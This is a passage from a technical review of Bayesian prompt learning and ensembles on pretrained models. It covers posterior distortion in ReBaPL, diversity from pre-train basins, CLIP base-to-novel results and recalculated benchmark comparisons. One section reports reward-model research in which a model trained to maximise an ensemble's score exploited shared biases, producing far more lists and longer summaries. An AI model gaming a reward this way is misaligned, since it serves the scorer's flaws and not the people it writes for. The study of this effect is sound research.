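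Both distances treat a batch as an unordered set, ignoring which representation belongs to which image. Suppose one prompt maps a cat to point 0 and a dog to point 1, and another prompt does the reverse. The two sets contain the same points, so $d=0$ although the prompts represent the images differently. The method also needs prompts that affect the image encoder. It runs on top of MaPLe and MMRL, which put trainable vectors in both encoders. With CoOp, which changes only the text, every prompt would give the same image representations, so there would be no repulsion.

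Bendou and colleagues illustrate the repulsive force on a mixture of two Gaussians, using Langevin dynamics and ordinary distance between parameters. The first cycle ends at one peak, and the second, from a new starting point, ends at the same peak without repulsion but at the other peak with it. When they make ξ very large, the force dominates the path. The force depends only on the previous cycle, so a third cycle could return to the first peak.

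The main experiments use three cycles of five passes through the data, with one sample taken from each cycle. Training took just under 11 minutes, about the same as 15 passes of ordinary MaPLe. Prediction with three prompts took 277 milliseconds instead of 242, but this was on four GPUs in parallel. On a single GPU, three prompts would need about three times the computation of one.

### Why the samples no longer come from the exact posterior

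Changing the balance between gradient and noise changes the distribution that a chain samples. If we multiply the variance of the Langevin noise by $T$, the chain samples from a density proportional to $p(\theta\mid D)^{1/T}$ instead of the posterior. For a Gaussian posterior, this multiplies the variance of the samples by $T$. Setting $T<1$ gives the cold posterior that Izmailov and colleagues tried, and setting $T>1$ gives samples that fit the data less well than samples from the posterior.

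The scale of the gradient matters in the same way. $U$ sums over all $n$ training examples, so a gradient estimate from a batch of $m$ has to be multiplied by $n/m$. The formula printed in ReBaPL has $m/n$, which is probably a mistake, but code that used it would weaken the data relative to the noise by a factor of $(n/m)^2$.

In SVGD, the repulsion strength γ plays the role of temperature. For a very large number of particles with density $q$, integration by parts turns the average movement into

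$$\int k(\theta',\theta)\,\bigl[\nabla\log p(\theta'\mid D)-\gamma\,\nabla\log q(\theta')\bigr]\,q(\theta')\,d\theta'.$$

This is zero when $q$ is proportional to $p(\theta\mid D)^{1/\gamma}$. The particles therefore target the posterior when the repulsion is set to $\gamma=1$. Tuning $\gamma$ to another value for better test results, as Bella allows, makes them target a different distribution. With only five particles, even $\gamma=1$ gives little guarantee that they match the posterior.

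The only correct value for ReBaPL's force is zero, because SGHMC already samples from the posterior in the ideal case. Adding a force $-\nabla V$ to a Langevin chain replaces $U$ by $U+V$, which multiplies the density by $e^{-V}$ and makes settings near the previous sample less likely. Suppose a posterior has two narrow peaks at −2 and 2, with 90 percent of the probability at the first, and $V=1/(d^2+1)$, where $d$ is the distance from the previous sample. The factor is $e^{-1}=0.37$ at the peak holding the previous sample and $e^{-1/17}=0.94$ at the other. If each cycle samples this altered density perfectly, the chain spends 19 percent of its cycles at the smaller peak instead of the correct 10 percent.

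The actual update distorts the density more as each cycle proceeds. The step size α multiplies the gradient of $\tilde U$ but not the force, which acts on the prompt directly. At a constant α with correct noise, the chain would approximately sample from a density proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(-U(\theta)-\frac{\eta\,\xi}{\alpha}\,V(\theta)\Bigr),$$

so the repulsion gains influence as α shrinks. With the published settings for MaPLe, its coefficient is $\eta/2$ at the start of a cycle and $50\eta$ once α has fallen to a hundredth of its initial value. The prompts that ReBaPL saves come from the end of the cycle, where the distortion is greatest.

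Departing from the posterior does not necessarily harm predictions, since HMC did poorly on noisy digits. But researchers then tune the strength of the repulsion or noise for good results, much as they would tune the strength of a penalty.

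## Do models adapted from the same pretrained model differ enough?

Repulsion and added noise can push adapters apart, but the adapters all build on the same pretrained weights. Since 2020, researchers have measured how much this shared starting point limits the differences between fine-tuned models. Most early experiments trained every weight of image networks that are small by current standards, so their exact figures may not carry over to adapters on large models.

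### The pre-train basin

Take two trained settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and move in a straight line from one to the other:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_1+\alpha\,\theta_2,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

Two models are linearly connected if the loss along the straight line between their weights never rises much above the losses at its ends. Otherwise, a barrier separates them. A basin is, roughly, a region where the loss is low on the straight line between any two points and higher just outside the region.

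Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barriers between two networks that started from the same ImageNet weights and were fine-tuned on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art or quick sketches. Networks trained from random weights on the same data had clear barriers between them, even when both started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned networks also made similar mistakes. On the X-rays, their early-stage features had a similarity of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for networks trained from scratch.

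The distances between the weights also suggest that fine-tuning runs have much in common. On photographs, the fine-tuned weights were about 165 units from the pretrained ones and 193 units from those of a second fine-tuned network. If both runs had moved the weights equally far in unrelated directions, the two networks would be $165\sqrt2\approx233$ units apart. A distance of 193 implies a cosine of about 0.3 between the directions.

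Two models in the same basin can still disagree on shifted data. In the two-parameter model of shape and background, the settings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are linearly connected but give opposite answers on images whose shape and background conflict.

Fine-tuning from one checkpoint can lead to different loss basins. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the fine-tuning data and the random starting values of the last layer. They performed similarly on ordinary test sentences but fell into two basins with a barrier between them. Models in the smaller basin tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, and so might infer "the actor paid the lawyer" from "the lawyer paid the actor".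 Those in the larger basin were more sensitive to syntax. A Gaussian fitted around one trained model would probably miss the other strategy, while several separate runs might find both.

### One checkpoint or five

In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy an ensemble loses when its networks share a pretrained checkpoint. They used five checkpoints of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, from independent ImageNet pretraining runs. They compared an ensemble of five networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint with an ensemble of five networks each fine-tuned from a different checkpoint, averaging the networks' predictions in both cases. They repeated the comparison for pretraining with labels and for a self-supervised method, which doesn't need labels. They tested the ensembles on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of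 small photographs, and SUN-397, which has 397 kinds of scene. The figures are percentage accuracies.

| Task | Pretraining | One checkpoint | Five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | With labels | 97.52 | 97.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | With labels | 85.65 | 86.82 |
| SUN-397 | With labels | 62.23 | 64.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Without labels | 97.97 | 98.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | Without labels | 87.33 | 88.10 |
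| SUN-397 | Without labels | 65.77 | 67.04 |

Where the accuracy of single networks is also known, ensembles fine-tuned from one checkpoint lose between a third and a half of the accuracy gain from averaging. On CIFAR-100 with labelled pretraining, a single network scored 84.47 percent. Averaging five networks from one checkpoint added 1.2 points, while averaging five from separate checkpoints added 2.4. With unlabelled pretraining, the one-checkpoint ensemble kept 64 percent of the separate-checkpoint gain on CIFAR-100 and 53 percent on SUN-397. Varying the learning rate, weight decay and training length between runs improved both kinds of ensemble, but a gap remained between them. On chest X-rays, however, the two kinds differed little.

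Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured the diversity of two networks' predictions by dividing the share of images on which they chose different classes by the larger of their error rates, then multiplying by 100. On CIFAR-100, with pretraining that used no labels, networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint scored 66 and networks from separate checkpoints scored 80. Error rates were near 14 percent, so networks from the same checkpoint disagreed on about 9 percent of the images and those from separate checkpoints on about 11 percent.

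Samples from approximate posteriors differed much less. Five networks drawn from a Laplace approximation had a diversity of 35, and their average scored 86.01 percent, almost the same as a single network's 85.96. SWAG samples had a diversity of 37 and reached 86.99 percent. On SUN-397, Laplace samples again added almost nothing, but SWAG matched five separate fine-tuning runs. These experiments sampled all the network's weights, so they do not directly measure the spread of a LoRA posterior.

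### Moving further from the checkpoint

Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues asked whether a wider search from one pretrained checkpoint could replace it. After ordinary fine-tuning, they built snapshot ensembles by running learning-rate cycles like ReBaPL's, but without the repulsion or added noise. Each cycle starts from the network saved at the end of the previous one. Higher learning rates and longer cycles move the network further from the pretrained checkpoint.

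They also proposed StarSSE, a variant that fine-tunes one network as usual, then starts every later cycle from that network's weights instead of from the end of the previous cycle. The later networks surround the first like the points of a star, and the distance from the pretrained weights does not build up with each cycle.

The table gives results for CIFAR-100 with label-free pretraining. The last column is the mean accuracy of the individual networks on CIFAR-100-C, a version of the test set with 19 kinds of image corruption.

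| Five networks | Diversity | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of ensemble | One network, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs, one checkpoint | 66 | 85.96 | 87.33 | 58.5 |
| Separate runs, five checkpoints | 80 | 85.96 | 88.10 | 58.5 |
| Snapshots, staying close | 47 | 85.87 | 86.57 | 57.8 |
| Snapshots, best setting | 72 | 85.27 | 87.11 | 57.6 |
| Snapshots, moving far | 81 | 82.52 | 85.60 | 54.2 |
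| StarSSE, best setting | 72 | 85.79 | 87.63 | 57.9 |
| StarSSE, moving far | 82 | 83.65 | 86.20 | 55.5 |

As the snapshots move away from the checkpoint, they become more diverse and their ensemble at first improves. The ensemble then gets worse because the individual networks lose accuracy faster than diversity can compensate. The snapshots that moved furthest were as diverse as networks from five checkpoints, but their ensemble was 2.5 points less accurate. They had also left the basin, since a barrier separated the first network from the last. Their test accuracy fell from cycle to cycle while their training accuracy did not, which suggests that they were overfitting and losing what they had learned in pretraining.

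At its best setting, StarSSE stayed in the pretraining basin and closed about 40 percent of the accuracy gap between ensembles fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint and ensembles fine-tuned from five. With labelled pretraining, it closed about 80 percent of the gap on SUN-397, reaching 64.20 percent accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse than an ensemble of separate fine-tuning runs.

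A penalty can also keep the search in the basin. Sadrtdinov and colleagues raised the accuracy of the far-moving snapshot ensemble from 85.60 to 87.26 percent by penalising distance from the first fine-tuned network. A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, designed to protect those most important for the pretraining task, barely helped. That penalty resembles the prior that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues learned from pretraining, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues suspect that such Gaussian priors are useful only within the basin.

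On the corrupted images, the best snapshot and StarSSE ensembles did worse than five separate runs from the same checkpoint. Averaging the StarSSE networks' weights into a "model soup" did better than those runs. Ensembles that had stayed very close to the first network gained almost nothing from extra members. Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute the shortfall against separate runs to the lower accuracy of the individual networks, because the StarSSE networks were still more diverse than the separately fine-tuned ones (67 against 63). This explanation is tentative, since the drop in individual accuracy was smaller than the variation between runs. Networks from five checkpoints had a diversity of 76 on the same images, with no loss of individual accuracy.

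With a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, both snapshots and StarSSE at their best settings clearly beat separate runs from one checkpoint. The test used ordinary ImageNet images, so it does not show whether the advantage holds under distribution shift. It also did not measure the gap between one CLIP checkpoint and several, because pretraining several CLIP models would have cost too much.

### Diversity from pretraining

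Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, compared ensembles built from one pretrained model with ensembles built from many, on 19 image tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. For every task they fine-tuned about 60 networks and used validation data to choose up to 15 for an ensemble. When all the networks came from one pretrained model and differed in their training settings, the ensembles averaged 75.6 percent accuracy. Using many pretrained models raised this to 76.8 percent. The gain was larger on shifted versions of ImageNet, averaging 2.2 points.

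Mustafa and colleagues made most of those pretrained models by training one general model for two more passes on different slices of the pretraining data, rather than pretraining each one separately. The ensembles in the ImageNet comparison used only these specialist models. Ensembles built only from 15 general models with different random seeds show the effect of separate pretraining more clearly. They averaged 76.5 percent on the 19 tasks, 0.9 points more than ensembles from one pretrained model. The specialists' results suggest that brief extra training on varied data can supply some useful diversity with much less compute than pretraining again.

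### Reward models that share their mistakes

Yang and Park's small language models varied far more between pretraining runs than between fine-tuning runs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in reward models, which score responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers use these scores to select responses or to train another model. Both uses favour responses that the reward model overrates, which shifts the reward model's inputs away from its training data.

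Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, up to three billion weights, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary validation data.

To measure shared errors, they had one reward model choose the best of 64 summaries and the others score its choice. At the largest size, the choosing model gave its choice an average score of 2.88, models from the same pretraining run gave 2.63, and models from other runs gave 2.35. Judged by the models from other runs, the choosing model had overrated its choice by 0.53. Models that shared its pretraining scored the choice lower by less than half of this excess, and by less than a third of the corresponding excess at the two smaller sizes.

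The ensembles differed accordingly. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a larger reward model scored the selected response higher than one from the original model.

| Reward model | Summaries (best of 64) | Assistant replies (best of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Five models, one pretraining run | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Five models, five pretraining runs | 90.0 | 81.6 |

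The judge was trained on the same preference data, so it may have made some of the same errors. When a separate language model, PaLM 2, was the judge, ensembles from different pretraining runs still did better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on assistant replies.

Separate pretraining did not remove every shared error. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the average score of five separately pretrained reward models, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent, compared with 8 percent in the preference data. A summarising model trained the same way doubled the length of its summaries. The five reward models had learned from the same kind of text and the same preferences, and they overrated the same features. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes this limit mathematically.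 As the ensemble grows, independent errors average out, but the trained model converges to the one that is best under the average reward, which still includes any bias the members share.

### Sampling around current models

Larger pretrained models might have more varied solutions close by. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding small Gaussian noise to all the weights of Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The share of noisy copies that beat the original on a task grew with model size. So did a measure of diversity,

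$$\mathcal D=1-\frac1{M(M-1)}\sum_{j\ne k}C_{jk},$$

where $M$ is the number of tasks and $C_{jk}$ is the correlation between the copies' rankings on tasks $j$ and $k$. It is 0 if the same copies do best on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated on average. This measures specialisation between tasks, whereas a Bayesian average needs useful disagreement about inputs from one task. Chance differences in the rankings would also push $\mathcal D$ towards 1.

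Gan and Isola then created as many as 5,000 noisy copies, kept the 50 that did best on labelled examples and took a majority vote of their answers. This was competitive with reinforcement learning, but some of the gain was superficial. For a three-billion-weight model on school maths problems, 19.0 points of the gain came from correcting the format of answers and 12.3 from answering new questions correctly.

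Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, obtained similar gains without changing any weights. They added a fixed random bias to each copy's scores for all possible output tokens, and kept the selection and voting. On a set of harder maths problems, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3 to 81.3 percent. Adding noise to the weights reached 74.7 percent with the same number of copies and 80.7 percent with five times as many. Sampling 50 answers from the original model and voting reached 77.7 percent.

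Noise in the weights changed accuracy on shifted images only slightly, even for DINOv3, an image model with almost seven billion weights. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group of images and its change in percentage points.

| Images | Original model | Noise in weights | Random class biases | Calculated class biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 35.1 | +1.0 | +6.2 | +3.7 |
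| Birds on misleading backgrounds | 78.9 | +0.3 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

The last column comes from a formula that matches how often the model predicts each class to how often that class occurs in labelled validation images. Dufour and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from random biases comes from a similar correction. These results show that gains from an ensemble of perturbed models need not come from different knowledge in the weights. They do not rule out useful diversity in LoRA samples, because random noise around a pretrained model is not a posterior over adapters.

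Nam and Lee (2024), in *Ex Uno Pluria*, compared posterior approximations on a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. If an ensemble averages its members' raw scores, its loss equals their mean loss minus a measure of their disagreement. For SWAG samples this was 0.498 − 0.015 = 0.483, while the single network at the centre of the SWAG distribution had a loss of 0.488. The samples were on average worse than the single network, and their disagreement only slightly more than made up for it. Randomly rounding the same network's weights to five-bit numbers, without using a posterior, gave a slightly lower ensemble loss of 0.507 − 0.026 = 0.481.

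### Doubt about the pretrained model

A posterior over adapters takes the pretrained weights as given. Write $W$ for these weights, and suppose that we were also unsure which pretrained model to use. The full Bayesian average would be

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\iint p(y\mid x,\theta,W)\,p(\theta\mid D,W)\,p(W\mid D)\,d\theta\,dW.$$

The adapter methods fix $W$ at the one available checkpoint and average only over θ. For a predicted probability $f$, the law of total variance separates what they include from what they leave out:

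$$\operatorname{Var}(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_W\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f\mid W)\bigr]}_{\text{between adapters on one model}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_W\bigl(\mathbb E[f\mid W]\bigr)}_{\text{between pretrained models}}.$$

Drawing more adapters, or sampling their posterior more accurately, improves the estimate of variation between adapters on the chosen pretrained model but gives no information about variation between pretrained models. Eisenstein and colleagues make the same point about reward ensembles built from LoRA adapters, which reflect uncertainty from the limited number of preference examples but not uncertainty about the pretrained features.

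A CoOp prompt leaves the image encoder unchanged, so it cannot separate images that the encoder maps to the same vector. If a benign and a malignant tumour share a vector, every prompt gives both images the same class probabilities. Prompts sampled from the posterior may all give a confident wrong answer for one of the tumours, and no prior on the prompt can make them distinguish the two images.

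LoRA can change a model's features, so a posterior over its low-rank updates can represent some uncertainty about those features. But every sample adds its update to the same pretrained weights $W_0$, so the posterior does not cover the features that another pretraining run might have learned. Covering those requires several pretrained models, or perhaps training copies of one model further on different data, as Mustafa and colleagues did with their specialists.

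## Does it help image-text models recognise classes absent from training?

A CoOp prompt changes the vector of every class name that follows it, including names absent from training, so averaging the predictions of several prompts might cancel some errors on new classes. Most of the evidence comes from the base-to-novel test. Many of the reported gains are around one percentage point, so small differences in set-up, and even in arithmetic, can change which method ranks first.

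### The base-to-novel test

The test uses eleven image datasets. ImageNet and Caltech101 contain general objects. OxfordPets, StanfordCars, Flowers102, Food101 and FGVCAircraft require finer distinctions within one category. SUN397 contains scenes, UCF101 human actions, DTD textures and EuroSAT satellite images. Researchers split each dataset's classes into two halves, base and novel, and train on 16 labelled images from each base class. They measure accuracy on each half separately, so the model never has to choose between a base class and a novel one.

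"Novel" only means absent from fine-tuning, and CLIP's pretraining data may have included many of these classes. Without any adaptation, CLIP scores 74.22 percent on the novel halves, higher than its 69.34 percent on the base halves. The test therefore largely measures whether adaptation preserves CLIP's existing ability to recognise these classes. The novel images also come from the same collections as the training images, so their style is much the same.

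Guo and Gu (2025), in *MMRL*, collected these published averages over the eleven datasets.

| Method | Base | Novel | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 |
| ProDA | 81.56 | 72.30 | 76.65 |
| MaPLe | 82.28 | 75.14 | 78.55 |

Compared with CLIP, CoOp gains 13 points on the base classes but loses 11 on the novel ones, so the harmonic mean of its base and novel accuracy is almost equal to CLIP's. Its successor, CoCoOp, computes a vector from each image and adds it to the prompt. ProDA learns several prompts and fits a Gaussian to the class vectors they produce, but predicts with the mean vectors. MaPLe trains prompts for both encoders and computes the image prompts from the text prompts with a trained linear map.

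There are two ways to average the harmonic mean over datasets. Taking the harmonic mean of the two average accuracies gives 71.66 for CoOp. Calculating a harmonic mean for each dataset and averaging the eleven results gives 70.83. Published tables sometimes mix the two methods.

### Gaussian prompts

Derakhshani, Sanchez and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Prompt Learning for Image-Language Model Generalization*, were the first to treat prompt learning as Bayesian inference. For each image $x$, a small network outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian. The method draws $K$ vectors from it and adds each one to all $L$ trained prompt vectors:

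$$\mathbf p_k=[p_1+r_k,\;\dots,\;p_L+r_k],\qquad r_k\sim\mathcal N(\mu(x),\Sigma(x)).$$

It then averages the $K$ sets of class probabilities. Training maximises an evidence lower bound with a standard normal prior on $r$. It learns single values for the small network's weights and the vectors $p_i$, so the Gaussian represents uncertainty about the prompt for one image and is not a posterior over the adapted parameters. A simpler, "unconditional" version learns one Gaussian for all images, which is closer to such a posterior.

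The image-dependent version averaged 74.94 percent on novel classes, 3.25 points above CoCoOp. EuroSAT and FGVCAircraft account for about three quarters of that gain. On the ten datasets other than EuroSAT, the method averaged 74.9 percent, slightly less than unadapted CLIP's 75.2 percent.

High accuracy on novel classes can also mean that a method has adapted very little. *Patch-Prompt Aligned Bayesian Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports base-class scores that appear to be for the unconditional version of its method. On DTD, that version reached only 57.67 percent on the base classes, compared with 77.01 for CoCoOp and 53.24 for unadapted CLIP. It was more accurate than CoCoOp on the novel classes, but its harmonic mean of base and novel accuracy was lower, at 58.18 compared with 64.85.

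An ablation by Derakhshani and colleagues helps separate the effect of averaging from that of training. The "mean prompt" makes a single prediction using only the centre of the Gaussian, $\mu(x)$. The table gives accuracy on novel classes. CoCoOp's figures are averages over three seeds, and the others come from a single seed.

| Dataset | CoCoOp | Mean prompt | One sample | Average of 20 samples |
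|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 56.00 | 59.80 | 56.40 | 62.90 |
| EuroSAT | 60.04 | 59.90 | 64.50 | 74.80 |
| FGVCAircraft | 23.71 | 34.10 | 33.00 | 35.00 |
| Flowers102 | 71.75 | 73.50 | 72.30 | 74.00 |
| UCF101 | 73.45 | 76.50 | 75.60 | 77.10 |

The average of 20 samples beats the mean prompt on every dataset, by 15 points on EuroSAT and by 1.3 points across the other four. On those four, the mean prompt is already 4.7 points above CoCoOp. Most of the improvement over CoCoOp on these four therefore seems to come from training with noise and a KL penalty, and a single prompt can keep that benefit. The mean prompt is only a stand-in for a MAP estimate, because it was not trained to be the best single prompt.

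The same ablation shows that the standard normal prior describes good prompts poorly. When Derakhshani and colleagues drew $r$ from it, accuracy on novel classes fell to 26.6 percent on DTD and 7.7 percent on FGVCAircraft. A posterior that kept the prior's full spread along some directions, as in the HMC experiments on digits, could therefore greatly reduce accuracy, but the fitted Gaussian evidently avoids this.

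They also compared their method with a simple group of prompts started from different hand-written phrases. On these five datasets, the group averaged 59.4 percent on novel classes, compared with 57.0 for CoCoOp and 63.5 for the Bayesian method with its tuned settings. However, they trained the prompts together and averaged their text vectors, so this was not an ensemble of separate runs.

### Distributions for each class, and particles

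PBPrompt, a method by Liu and colleagues, gives each class its own distribution of prompts. It draws a vector from a Gaussian that depends on the class name, and a small attention network turns this vector into the prompt. An additional loss term pulls the class vectors towards the vectors of patches in the training images. PBPrompt's harmonic mean of accuracy on seen and unseen classes averaged 77.86, two points above CoCoOp's.

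Liu and colleagues also tested the two parts separately. On Caltech101, Flowers102 and DTD, the average harmonic mean was 81.3 with the random prompts alone, 78.8 with the patch loss alone and 82.1 with the full method, compared with 80.8 for CoCoOp. The random prompts contribute more than the patch loss. Some of their benefit could come from the new network and the separate prompt for each class that they introduce, but Liu and colleagues report that the randomness mattered more than the extra parameters.

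*Make Prompts Adaptable* (Cho, Bae and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Gaussian with particles. Its method, APP, trains four prompts with SVGD, the algorithm in which particles repel one another. APP centres the prior on a vector computed from the training images. It also computes a prompt from each test image and gives that prompt's text vectors a weight of 30 percent.

Using a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, APP scored 83.0 percent on base classes and 65.8 on novel ones, for a harmonic mean of 73.4. Cho and colleagues found that APP beat ProDA (71.8) and CoCoOp (61.4) with the same encoder. However, Liu and colleagues obtained 69.7 for CoCoOp with ResNet-50, eight points more, so some of the gains over baselines may come from how well each group ran the baselines. Bendou and colleagues list APP's ResNet-50 results beside results from the stronger ViT-B/16 encoder, which makes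 APP look worse than it should.

One comparison in the APP study nearly tests posterior approximation against several ordinary prompts. Cho and colleagues trained four prompts with either SGD or SVGD, without the special prior, on one, two or four images per class. On Caltech101 and Food101, the two versions differed by less than 0.3 points. On EuroSAT, SVGD was ahead by 0.4 to 2.5 points, but the standard deviations between runs were 2 to 4 points. The experiment tested only classes seen in training, so it doesn't show whether repulsion helps on novel ones.

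Cheng and Han's VaMP (2025) returned to a single Gaussian but used prompts in both encoders, with a prior that depends on the class. Bendou and colleagues left VaMP, the most closely related method, out of their experiments because its code was not public, so their claim to the best results does not cover it.

Using several prompts might also help for a reason unrelated to posterior uncertainty. *A Retrospect to Multi-prompt Learning across Vision and Language* (2025) argues that learning a single prompt can increase the mismatch between CLIP's image and text vectors, and that using several limits this. If so, several prompts could help even if they weren't drawn from a posterior.

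### ReBaPL's results

ReBaPL, the cyclical sampler with repulsion between cycles, is the most direct test because it adds posterior sampling to existing prompt methods. Bendou and colleagues applied it to the prompt methods MaPLe and MMRL, averaging the predictions of three prompts, one from each cycle. They also reran the original methods on the same hardware with the same seeds. The last column of the table lists the harmonic means, all recalculated from the average accuracies.

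| Method | Base | Novel | Harmonic mean, as printed | Harmonic mean, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaPLe | 82.03 | 75.03 | 78.37 | 78.37 |
| MaPLe + ReBaPL without repulsion | 83.39 | 75.47 | 78.93 | 79.23 |
| MaPLe + ReBaPL | 83.28 | 76.08 | 79.52 | 79.52 |
| MMRL | 85.54 | 76.52 | 80.59 | 80.78 |
| MMRL + ReBaPL | 85.74 | 77.44 | 81.38 | 81.38 |

With MaPLe, the harmonic mean rises by 1.15 points and improves on all eleven datasets. With MMRL, the printed gain is 0.79 points, but Bendou and colleagues seem to have calculated the compared figures in different ways. The recalculated gain is 0.60 points.

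Recalculation also reduces repulsion's share of MaPLe's gain from about half in the printed figures to a quarter, or 0.29 points out of 1.15. The rest comes from the cyclical sampler and averaging three prompts. Repulsion raises accuracy on novel classes by 0.6 points and slightly lowers it on base classes. The choice of distance hardly matters, since the Wasserstein version scores 79.44.

EuroSAT again has a large influence, accounting for about 60 percent of MMRL's total gain on novel classes across the eleven datasets. ReBaPL raises MMRL's accuracy on EuroSAT's novel classes from 77.20 to 83.63 percent, but this result depends on only five kinds of land cover, half of EuroSAT's ten classes. Without EuroSAT, ReBaPL raises MMRL's harmonic mean by 0.30 points. MaPLe's gain is more evenly spread and remains at 0.99 points. Bendou and colleagues average three seeds but do not report how much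 the results varied between them, so a difference of 0.30 is hard to interpret.

The reruns also differ from earlier results on ImageNet. MaPLe's published accuracy on ImageNet's novel classes is 70.54 percent, but the rerun gives 66.97, lower than unadapted CLIP's 68.14. ReBaPL raises the rerun's accuracy to 68.80, a clear gain but still below ordinary MaPLe's published score.

### Is the gain due to averaging?

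Results on DTD suggest that a single sample is not enough. With one cycle, ReBaPL's harmonic mean was about 67.5, almost the same as MaPLe's. It rose to about 70.5 with three cycles and 72 with ten, then levelled off. But each extra cycle also adds training, and Bendou and colleagues do not report how the second and third prompts performed individually. If the later prompts were better than the first, some of the gain would come from further training rather than from averaging. ReBaPL's gain over MaPLe was also largest on DTD, so extra cycles may help less on other datasets.

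Increasing the number of samples per cycle from one to five raised the harmonic mean on Flowers102 only from 84.07 to 84.22. This suggests that samples from the same cycle are too similar for averaging to help much.

A second experiment on Flowers102 tested whether longer training explains ReBaPL's gain, since ReBaPL makes 15 passes through the data in total and MaPLe normally makes five. When Bendou and colleagues trained ordinary MaPLe for 15 passes, accuracy rose from 96.33 to 97.23 percent on base classes but fell from 73.33 to 70.90 percent on novel classes. The harmonic mean of the two dropped from 83.27 to 82.00, while ReBaPL reached 84.35. On this dataset, training one prompt for longer cannot explain the gain.

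Bendou and colleagues do not report the obvious remaining control, an ensemble of three ordinary MaPLe runs, each trained for five passes from a different seed. It would need about as much training as ReBaPL and the same three predictions per image. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Sadrtdinov and colleagues, separate runs slightly outperformed the best ordinary snapshot ensemble, so a plain ensemble of prompts might recover much of ReBaPL's gain. Without that comparison, the results are stronger evidence for averaging several prompts than for sampling them from a posterior.

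Prediction would take a similar amount of time for both, and longer than with a single regularised prompt. On four GPUs, adding a fourth ReBaPL prompt raised the delay from 277 to 299 milliseconds.

### PromptSRC, a regularised rival

PromptSRC trains a single setting with penalties for departing from unadapted CLIP. Khattak and colleagues use separate prompts for the image and text encoders, and their full loss is

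$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_1\lVert f_\theta-f_0\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert w_\theta-w_0\rVert_1+D\bigl(p_\theta,p_0\bigr).$$

Here $f$ is an image vector, $w$ a class vector and $p$ the class probabilities. The subscript 0 marks values from unadapted CLIP, and $D$ is the KL divergence. Khattak and colleagues compute $w_0$ by averaging CLIP's text vectors over several phrases for each class, so the target does not depend on one wording.

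When PromptSRC averages its prompts over training, it weights them unequally. If $\theta_e$ is the prompt after pass $e$, the final prompt is

$$\bar\theta=\sum_e\omega_e\theta_e,$$

where the weights $\omega_e$ follow a bell curve and add up to one. Early prompts have learned little about the task, and very late ones tend to fit it too closely, so the curve can give both less weight. A comparison between PromptSRC and ReBaPL is therefore partly a comparison between averaging parameters and averaging predictions.

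PromptSRC's published scores are 84.26 percent on base classes and 76.10 percent on novel ones, for a harmonic mean of 79.97. Bendou and colleagues reran PromptSRC and got a harmonic mean of 78.61, which is 0.91 points below MaPLe with ReBaPL. But the rerun has three problems.

The first is the method of averaging. The 78.61 is the mean of eleven harmonic means, while MaPLe's figures are harmonic means of average accuracies. Taking the harmonic mean of PromptSRC's printed averages, as MaPLe does, gives 79.37.

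The SUN397 results also contain an error. The printed base and novel accuracies, 92.93 and 74.17 percent, are the same as those for EuroSAT and do not give the printed harmonic mean of 80.53. If the printed novel average of 74.49 is right, SUN397's novel accuracy must be about 78.5 percent, and a harmonic mean of 80.53 then requires a base accuracy of about 82.7 percent. The error had raised PromptSRC's average base accuracy by almost a point, and correcting it lowers the overall harmonic mean to 78.96.

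Finally, PromptSRC's score of 23.67 percent on the novel classes of FGVCAircraft in the rerun may come from a failed run or unsuitable settings. Unadapted CLIP scores 36.29 percent, and a method that penalises departures from CLIP would not normally fall so far below it. Guo and Gu found that MMRL scored 0.84 points lower than PromptSRC on these classes. MMRL scored 37.1 percent in Bendou and colleagues' rerun, so a normal result for PromptSRC would be around 38 percent.

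The next table shows how these choices affect the comparison. Its last column gives the lead of MaPLe with ReBaPL, which has a harmonic mean of 79.52.

| PromptSRC result | Base | Novel | Harmonic mean | ReBaPL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun, as printed | 84.93 | 74.49 | 78.61 | +0.91 |
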